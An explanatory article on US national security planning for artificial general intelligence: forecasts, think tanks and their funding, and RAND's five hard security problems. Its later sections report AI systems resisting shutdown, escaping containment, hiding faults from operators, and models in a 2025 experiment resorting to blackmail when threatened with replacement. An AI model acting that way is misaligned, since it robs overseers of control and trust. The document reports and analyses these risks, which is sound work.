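# National security planning for artificial general intelligence in the late 2020s

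## What it means to plan for AGI as a security contingency

National security planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) means preparing a state for AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It developed from about 2023, mostly in American think tanks, and some governments have since adopted parts of it. Planners treat AGI roughly as defence ministries treat an invasion or health ministries treat a pandemic. They think officials should know how they would respond, even though nobody can predict whether or when it will happen.

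The two main statements of the case date from 2025. Joel Predd, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, wrote *Riding the Coming Wave* for RAND, and Chorev and Predd (2025) made the case to readers of *Foreign Affairs* in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*.

### Terms

Researchers do not agree on a single definition of AGI. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* uses the term to mean "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a higher bar because a system that only matched people would not meet it. Superintelligence means AI far above human ability in nearly every domain. Since September 2026 the US executive branch has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the phrase in an official title does not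 indicate how capable the AI is. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

Officials prepare a contingency plan for an event that may not happen. The plan sets out who will act, with what powers and on what trigger. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model equal to one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans in the field. A forecast would give the odds of that announcement by some date. A strategy would set out what the country wants from AI over the long run and how it means to get it; *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for instance, combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competition with rivals. A regulation would bind the company today, perhaps by making it notify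 the government before launch. A contingency plan would cover the government's response immediately after the announcement, including which official convenes the meeting, who checks the company's claim and what law lets anyone secure the model.

A contingency plan has not failed if the event never happens, unlike a forecast that misses its date. Girven accordingly describes the aim of RAND's crisis exercises as preparedness rather than prediction.

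### The argument

The case for planning rests on four premises:

1. AGI is technically credible within the period that officials plan for.
2. Its effects on security could be very large.
3. Warning may be shorter than the time a government needs to respond.
4. Officials will make most AI policy in the middle of crises.

If all four hold, the plans have to exist before the event does.

Planning for AGI can be worthwhile even if AGI is unlikely. Suppose *p* is the chance of the event, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *r* is the share of that loss a plan would avert. A plan that costs *c* is worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. Plans cost little compared with wars and pandemics, so a small *p* is enough to justify one. But the same calculation would justify planning for almost any imaginable catastrophe. *The rise of the futurists* criticises security policymakers for a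 similar shift from weighing probabilities to working through possibilities, using worst cases and even science fiction. The value of *r* is also unknown, since no government has yet had to use an AGI plan.

### Whether AGI is definite enough to plan for

Mitre and Predd accept AGI as "a technically credible possibility" and concede that its timeline and implications are uncertain. They argue that assuming AGI away would be the worse mistake, because it risks leaving a government "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop at Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, likewise urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

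Critics answer that planning for AGI is impossible because nobody can define it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term". *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In a follow-up that May, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. If that is true, nothing would trigger a contingency plan.

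The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among about 80 people from government, research and industry, who met in the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants wanted to stop relying on the term "AGI" and use definitions based on what a system can do, such as whether it can automate a large part of research and development, work alone over long periods, or shape a military outcome. One speaker defined AGI as a system able to "automate the process of automation". Participants expected such abilities to arrive unevenly and thought even partial advances could be dangerous.

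Thresholds make planning possible, but each one needs somebody who can tell whether a model has crossed it, and even exact thresholds leave room for argument. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets one in its safety policy at twice the fastest sustained rate of overall progress from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. In early November 2026 the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, looked at new evidence the same week and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already. Officials whose plan relied on that threshold would have spent the week debating whether to put the plan into effect.

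### How near it looked in late 2026

In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on the US defence news site Defense One on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Their reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could set off a runaway loop.

Much of the alarm that month came from one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic had given its researchers deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing. Outsiders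 cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast dates within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration to derive a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, under the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means AI good enough that a company would sooner fire its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at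 35 to 65%.

Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR had measured only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines dispute whether automated researchers could then produce an AI that beats experts in every other field, because progress there may depend on data from outside AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The task lengths extrapolated from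 benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Tadepalli's point seems right, and it weakens the case for expecting superintelligence in 2027. It has less effect on the case for planning, because automated AI research is one of the thresholds that the Capitol participants wanted governments to watch.

The changes in forecasts over the year are more telling than any single date. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described experts pushing their estimates back as they saw how uneven AI performance was. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. An official who had tied preparations to the latest forecast would have relaxed in January and panicked in November. All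 of these estimates come from companies, evaluators and independent forecasters, none from a government.

### Large effects and slow spread

The expected effects of AGI range from large to extreme. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of progress compressed into a decade, with results including highly destructive technologies and new ways of concentrating power. Mitre's example of a million programmers is more modest, but he told the senators that even they could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. He then described five hard security problems that AGI would pose.

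Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection concerns speed. *AI as Normal Technology* counts even world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. New technology passes through stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products on it, such as an AI code editor. Some people adopt the products early, but habits and institutions adapt only later. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, because testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. On this view, a major laboratory advance takes decades to spread through society, so existing institutions have time to cope.

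*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both sides of the dispute. The slow camp could point to a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster. METR's later findings at Anthropic have superseded that result, at least inside one frontier developer. The slow camp also expects resistance from the public and organised labour. The fast camp replies that electricity also took decades to raise productivity, and that people are adopting AI far more quickly. It adds that highly capable systems might solve their own deployment problems by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. According to the review, settling the dispute may require either observing how far more capable systems handle those barriers or developing a theory of how capable a system must be to overcome them.

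That impasse matters less to security planners than to economists, because some of the dangers could arise before AI is widely adopted. A model that can break into foreign networks, or that multiplies one company's research, can matter to other states even if it has only one user. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience against catastrophe, which overlaps with much of what the planners ask for. They disagree with the planners about measures that make sense only if AI is exceptional. A planner could accept their whole timetable and still want to know who would handle a company's report of a dangerous model.

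### Short warning and policy in crises

The third premise compares how much warning a government would get with how long it would take to respond, and the planners have shown more about the warning. Events in the autumn of 2026 made it plausible that warning could be short. In August, professional forecasters thought a speed-up very unlikely, but METR reported one in November, and it needed inside access to detect it. The planners' evidence on government response times is mostly historical.

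Chorev and Predd draw their examples from three presidencies. George W. Bush meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was pulling out of the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world drew the United States back. Joe Biden wanted a "stable and predictable" relationship with Moscow, but Russia then invaded Ukraine. In each case, they argue, policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the hardest form those forces might take. AI could disrupt a president's plans in the same way this decade, so they argue that leaders should prepare "whether one is bullish or bearish" about it.

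The three surprises support the claim that seeing a trend is no substitute for having a plan, which is enough for the argument. They cannot show that *most* policy comes out of crises, because they were picked for being surprises. *you yes you need a february 2020 checklist for ai policy*, a memo for an event in early 2026, uses the pandemic to argue that AI policy could become the world's most important issue almost overnight, and that whoever has detailed actions ready will be the one able to act.

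RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that governments must develop crisis tools and plans long before the crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who played officials in one of RAND's simulations had three priorities, one of which was a detailed response plan, ready before the crisis. This is weak evidence, because people who face a simulated emergency without a plan will tend to want one. But in January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists found that the US government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for future AI systems.

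A plan can establish who is in charge and still rely on measures that don't work. Planners usually guard against this with no-regret measures, which are worth taking in any scenario. Examples include government staff who can test models independently and a trusted channel to the frontier developers. Mowshowitz sets a stricter standard, under which a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027 or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027. He had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year.

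### Present military AI

Another objection is that, even if all this is true, rehearsing for superintelligence takes officials' time away from the AI systems that armed forces already use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, however, the government's scattered efforts already went largely to current systems, and officials neglected future ones. The federation's proposals also cover AI-driven escalation and standards for high-risk military uses, which officials can work on without waiting for AGI.

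Not all planners assume that the danger begins with AGI. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, raises the question of whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period beforehand. If they do, plans that wait for a single AGI moment will come too late, a point on which the critics and many planners agree.

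### Chronology, 2023–2026

- February 2023: OpenAI publishes *Planning for AGI and Beyond*.
- December 2023: RAND starts its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative.
- 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that very capable AI could overcome the usual barriers to adoption.
- March 2025: Mitre testifies to the Senate subcommittee; *Superintelligence Strategy* appears.
- April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor publish the "normal technology" essay.
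- July 2025: Chorev and Predd urge Washington to assume the worst.
- September 2025: Members of Congress and outside experts discuss AGI at the Capitol forum.
- June 2026: A US executive order calls for voluntary government access to top models before release.
- November 2026: METR reports the acceleration at Anthropic, and several forecasters bring their dates forward.

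## The think tanks that plan for AGI, and who funds them

A small group of American think tanks does most of the planning for AGI. RAND, a nonprofit that earns most of its income from US government research, has a centre devoted to it. Others treat AGI as part of their work on technology and rivalry with China. Private donors, several of whom fear that AI could cause a global catastrophe, help pay for RAND's AGI work. Critics have argued since 2023 that such funding determines which dangers US policymakers worry about.

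### RAND's AGI centre

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Mitre and Predd write that its researchers identify what AGI would let its owners do, trace the strategic consequences, and then analyse policies for dealing with them. The programme assumes that AGI is a credible possibility, so the amount it publishes is not evidence that AGI is near.

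The initiative is now RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, directed by Predd. It is part of the Global and Emerging Risks division, which also has centres on AI security and on China. RAND lists 75 publications and commentaries from the AGI work. The researchers also run a newsletter, where they can try out hypotheses faster than in long reports. One recent post argued that states will have less time to adapt to AGI than they had with nuclear weapons. Another used a new dataset of AI companies to examine how American innovation would fare if the next breakthroughs did not come from ever-larger language models.

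The centre's other main product is a series of crisis simulations called "Day After" games. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours by October 2025. Each session lasts two hours, so a typical one had about 13 players. RAND now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The first two public reports, both from October 2025, covered only ten runs between them.

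### The other programmes

RAND and Perry World House, at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers from six experts in 2025 and published them together. The contributors disagreed sharply on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive power more widely available. Some thought traditional arms control would not suit AGI well and proposed alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

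The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026, on how the United States or China might gain or lose power through AGI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen has written about the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House launched to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Nguyen's priorities for the force include industry self-regulation, the security of openly released models and talks with China (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

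The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wants the United States to win the AGI competition. Its January 2025 memo, *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition*, called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. RAND's researchers have put more weight on stability. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aimed to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies, including a global security architecture that would maintain enough stability among competitors.

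These programmes differ widely about strategy, but most of them address the same question of what Washington should do about Beijing. That framing is open to challenge. In April 2026 Chan (2026), in testimony published by the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want instead to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. If Chan is right, China would not be competing with an American crash programme to build AGI.

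The programmes also share people. Mitre and Predd founded RAND's programme and helped edit the Perry World House collection, so agreement between the two institutions is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected institutions would be.

### Routes into government

RAND's AGI planners know the government largely because they have worked in it. Mitre spent more than a decade at the Pentagon, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, and became RAND's chief research officer in January 2026. Chorev was principal deputy director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff before joining RAND in March 2025, and a year later he took charge of the division that contains the AGI centre. Emma Borden, the centre's associate director, held Pentagon policy posts from 2021 to 2025. Jason Matheny, RAND's president since July 2022, previously led White House policy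 on technology and national security.

Pirate Wires, a technology news site, found that most of President Biden's top AI staff also moved to universities and think tanks. Former officials know how decisions get made and whom to call. But many of their contacts probably left government when they did, and Donald Trump has since reversed much of the AI policy they worked on.

Think tanks reach Congress most visibly through testimony. Mitre testified before senators in March 2025, and his colleague Jeff Alstott had testified in September 2023 on existential risks from AI, especially biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said after the 2023 session that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Think tanks also work with congressional staff in private. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that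 Alstott had drafted a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 staffers from both parties. He told recipients it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft was unfinished.

The best-documented case of influence is Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Section 4 required companies to report to the government on their development and testing of powerful models. In September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny citing press reports that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4 (Cruz 2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony.

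RAND acknowledges that it helped with the order. A spokesperson told Fox News, for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that its researchers gave policymakers technical expertise at their request and that Matheny himself had no role. The overlap alone would prove little, since Alstott testified only six weeks before the order and may have been recommending what the White House already intended.

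The order came about six weeks before RAND's AGI initiative began, and Alstott ran a different RAND centre, on technology and security policy. The influence was also short-lived, because Trump revoked the order within days of returning to office in January 2025. There is no record of the AGI centre having a comparable influence on any law or order, though its games and reports may have shaped how officials think.

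Fellowships place people in government offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays fellows who work on technology policy. In 2023 its fellows worked for three senators leading on AI legislation, in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND. The foundation Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals and does not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk. According to Politico, even critics thought the network of fellows had grown largely because Congress and the agencies lacked technical staff.

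A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, also lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the White House under this law. Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He later helped design limits on chip exports to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month, unlike a fellowship in which a donor pays for the official. Buchanan told the Examiner that he complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

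### Where RAND's money comes from

RAND received $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *How We're Funded*. About 71% came from federal agencies, about 19% from foundations and contributions, and under 1% from private companies.

The AGI centre is funded differently. RAND initiates the centre's research and pays for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts, without a government client. RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for clients to address. This let the centre start work before any agency asked for it, but it also means that no agency has commissioned its plans or has to act on them.

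RAND names 19 philanthropic supporters of the division that houses the centre. They include:

- Coefficient Giving, the name that Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of its money.
- Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation.
- Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype.
- Longview, Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden, which direct other people's donations.
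- The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American foundation with much wider interests.

Several of these donors belong to or work closely with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. RAND's list gives no amounts and covers the whole division, including its work on biology and climate. More detail is available for some gifts from Open Philanthropy:

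| Date | Amount | Stated use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on potential risks from advanced AI | Politico |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | Politico |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Several programmes, including policy training, RAND's graduate school and a China centre | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
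| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Policy training, the graduate school, the China centre and a research fund | Good Ventures |

The AGI initiative is not among the stated uses, although the research funds could have supported it. In every case the donor left the spending to Matheny's discretion.

### The dispute over donors

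The first critics wanted more regulation of the AI already in use. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought a licensing system would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write a White House blueprint for AI rights, argued that Congress gives technology so little attention that it may act only once. If so, time spent on speculative risks would take time away from present ones.

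Later critics, mostly Republicans, wanted less regulation. Cruz described the 2023 order as a plan to control speech and protect established companies. In November, Fortune (2025) covered the charge of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", associated with Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. By September 2026 the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Both groups of critics suspect that a few donors have too much say, though they want opposite policies.

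Both have pointed to financial ties with AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps govern the company. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest. Moskovitz promised to give away any returns, and in 2025 he moved the stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. These steps address personal profit but not whether the donors' beliefs have shaped the research agenda.

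RAND typically responds that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and nothing on record shows a donor changing one of its conclusions. CSET likewise claims complete discretion over its projects, and CNAS (2025) claims sole control over its ideas and publications.

But most of the criticism concerns which questions get asked, and a donor can influence that without changing any findings. Open Philanthropy explained one gift by saying that Matheny's past work had impressed it. A foundation that trusts a leader's priorities can fund him without directing his work. In a 2017 talk, Matheny publicly encouraged effective altruists to seek influence in government and think tanks, saying that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". That is ordinary advice for anyone who wants to change policy, but it makes it harder to believe that the donors and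 RAND's president arrived at the same concerns by chance.

The critics are probably right that philanthropy has funded more AGI work at RAND than government clients would have, but it is less clear that this has tilted the work toward extinction risk. RAND told Fox News that existential threat is "not the lens" through which it sees AI, and its games include economic disruption and cyberattacks as well as rogue AI. Schmidt's organisation took up AGI because of competition with China. The administration attacked effective altruism in September 2026 but had its own Super Intelligence Force by early October, so its dislike of the donors had not kept it from taking up the subject.

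The donors may soon have far more to give. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. If Berger's projection holds, some of the money for planning against dangerous AI will come from people whose wealth grows with the companies building it.

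## Five security problems that AGI would pose

RAND's AGI planners work from a list of five dangers. Mitre and Predd published it in February 2025 as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, and on 25 March Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. According to Mitre, AGI might:

- give a sudden and decisive "wonder weapon" to whoever gets there first;
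- shift the balance of power among states;
- help nonexperts develop weapons of mass destruction;
- become an independent actor outside human control;
- make conflict more likely while countries and companies race to build it.

The testimony is three pages long and gives no probabilities, so the case for each danger depends on the reasoning behind it. The other two witnesses, from the AI companies Scale AI and Cohere, spoke mainly about getting existing AI into the armed forces, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

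The political scientist James Fearon critiqued the list in detail for RAND's collection with Perry World House. He doubts that wonder weapons or shifts in power are likely enough to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He thinks weapons in the hands of nonexperts, and to some extent instability, deserve more attention. He takes no position on AI acting independently.

### Wonder weapons

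Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack in which an AGI would be so good at finding and exploiting flaws in a rival's networks that its owner could strike first and leave the rival unable to strike back online. Mitre calls this a "splendid first strike", nuclear strategists' term for an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists other candidates, including new weapons of mass destruction and defences strong enough to end mutually assured destruction, under which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. In a June 2025 talk, Mitre also named tools that accurately predict how complex situations will turn out, and said that no wonder weapon existed at the time.

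A lead in AI would have to pass through several stages to produce such a weapon. First, one country's developers would automate AI research, and a small lead would grow quickly because each generation of AI helps to build the next. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes these early stages. The country would then have to design the weapon, build it before anyone caught up, and trust it enough to use it. METR's finding that research at Anthropic had accelerated makes the early stages more plausible than they were when Mitre testified, but it has little bearing on the later ones.

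Fearon's objections concern those later stages. He complains that people who debate AGI often answer every countermeasure by imagining a further power for the AI, until no policy discussion is possible. He proposes some limits instead: AGI cannot break the laws of physics, predict which way an army will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, or make exact predictions about wars, which depend on far more interactions than anyone can observe.

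To overturn nuclear deterrence, a country would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or intercept almost all of them after launch. The first option means hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles simultaneously, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 37% of the time. With 5,000 steps, the figure falls below 1%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real attackers would build in backups, but they couldn't rehearse the whole operation and so wouldn't know their true odds. The defender could also add decoys, or keep its missile submarines in large lakes where enemy vessels can't hunt them.

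Rivals would respond to a perfect missile shield by going around it. They could smuggle small nuclear devices into cities or release nuclear-armed underwater drones from commercial ships near major ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

These are strong arguments against the idea that AGI would let one country conquer the world. They are weaker against Mitre's own example, which concerns cyber forces. Fearon accepts that if only one side could clear intruders from its networks and disable the other's command systems, its conventional forces might gain a large temporary advantage. He doesn't know whether that is realistic. He also accepts that China could use AGI-guided targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence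 would protect it only as far as the United States was willing to risk nuclear war on its behalf.

AI can speed up hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. But the Chinese group got into only a few of its targets, and a splendid first strike requires the attacker to disable every means of retaliation and to know that it has done so. Fearon adds that if two sides had penetrated each other's networks, both might become more cautious, because neither could trust its own systems to work.

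### Shifts in the balance of power

AGI could also change the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces put it to use. Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation for the claim that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. He expects widespread adoption to affect three contests:

- hiding forces against finding them;
- small numbers of precise weapons against large numbers of cheaper ones;
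- centralised command against decentralised command.

He does not say which side of each contest would benefit. AI might find mobile missile launchers in satellite images, for example, but it might also design better decoys.

This argument is in tension with the one about wonder weapons. If adoption matters more than invention, being first to AGI matters less, but a rival may never get the chance to catch up through better adoption if a decisive weapon can appear suddenly. A government worried about wonder weapons would put money into frontier research and secrecy, while one worried about adoption would spend it on training, procurement and factories.

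American planners disagree about how China compares. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AGI Memo* (2025) judged that the United States led in the performance of its best models but that China was better organised for adoption and infrastructure. At Mitre's hearing, Dan Tadross of Scale AI said China led in data, had drawn level in algorithms and trailed in computing power. He said China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labelling data in 2024, compared with less than $100 million in the United States, and that its armed forces had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of that year. Scale AI works on data for the Pentagon, so Tadross had a commercial reason to stress the gap. His figures measure spending and contracts, which are only the beginning of adoption.

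Karl Mueller, another contributor to RAND's collection, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, then copy the technology and try to make better use of it. If so, they would have more reason to steal American research than to sabotage it.

Fearon accepts that adoption matters but thinks it would give a country less power than Mitre implies, because an AGI-driven economic boom would not change how nuclear weapons affect conflict between major powers. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and under half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher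 risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

That still leaves much room for influence short of conquest, and for wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks the largest military gains from AGI may go to the country that makes its arms industry far more efficient. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. How well a country manages this probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI, so Fearon, though a critic, ends up supporting Mitre's point about adoption.

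### Nonexperts and weapons of mass destruction

Mitre warns that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step of making a dangerous weapon and tailoring the explanation to the user's situation. His written example is malware, and when Senator Jacky Rosen asked him about safeguards, he also mentioned a highly transmissible and lethal biological weapon.

Fearon argues that if AGI let anyone design, build and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would do it. Even if only one person in 100 million were willing, that would be 80 people. Fearon worries less about governments because they fear retaliation and infecting their own people, while a lone attacker may fear neither.

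This argument assumes that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle for such people. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, though he thinks AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may help with some of the practical work. Fearon notes that making and delivering chemical or biological weapons on an industrial scale adds difficulties and makes detection easier. A contagious pathogen would avoid many of these problems because it spreads by itself. Fearon cites a 2025 review of AI and biosecurity by Nicole Wheeler, who found experts divided on whether anyone can design an effective pandemic pathogen.

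Tests in 2025 suggested that expert knowledge was already becoming easier to obtain. In April, the Virology Capabilities Test compared AI models with virologists on practical laboratory questions. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% correctly, compared with about 22% for virologists working in their own specialities. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Neither the test nor Anthropic's decision shows whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Tadross also warned the senators that many models get inflated scores on tests that were in their training data, so evaluators need questions that developers haven't had access to.

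Still, fewer things have to go wrong for this danger to arise than for the others. A capable model only has to reach enough people, and one of them has to succeed. The danger doesn't depend on a race, a large lead over a rival or a machine with its own goals.

### AI that acts on its own

In Mitre's scenario, an AGI with advanced programming skills escapes its developer's containment systems and operates across the internet. It may be misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its designers or operators. At the extreme, it resists shutdown. It needs no malice or consciousness to do so, since an AI system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running.

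An AI could escape human control only if it had long-term goals that conflict with what people want, somewhere else to run, and enough skill to avoid detection, and if people were unable to cut it off. The security scholars in RAND's collection give this possibility little attention. Mueller sets aside the possibility of AI taking over military forces and starting wars, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term, without explaining why.

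A better objection is that operators can limit what an AI system does by controlling its access. Mitre partly accepts this. He told the senators that the Pentagon should consider kill switches and ways to cut a model off from particular applications. But operators will use a kill switch only if they notice that something is wrong, and a capable misaligned system might hide the problem.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists three documented patterns of alignment failure in current AI and argues that they would become catastrophic in an AGI that ran military or intelligence operations. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several developers worked as agents inside simulated companies. Some learned that their company planned to replace them or had changed its goals. Models from every developer sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmail. Anthropic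 had left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, so the experiment shows that models will do such things under pressure, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

Blackmail in a simulation also falls far short of surviving outside a developer's control, but an AI system may not have to escape to do harm. METR's findings show how much AI now contributes to research inside Anthropic. A misaligned system could do serious damage by sabotaging that research or tampering with its successors.

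### Instability during the race

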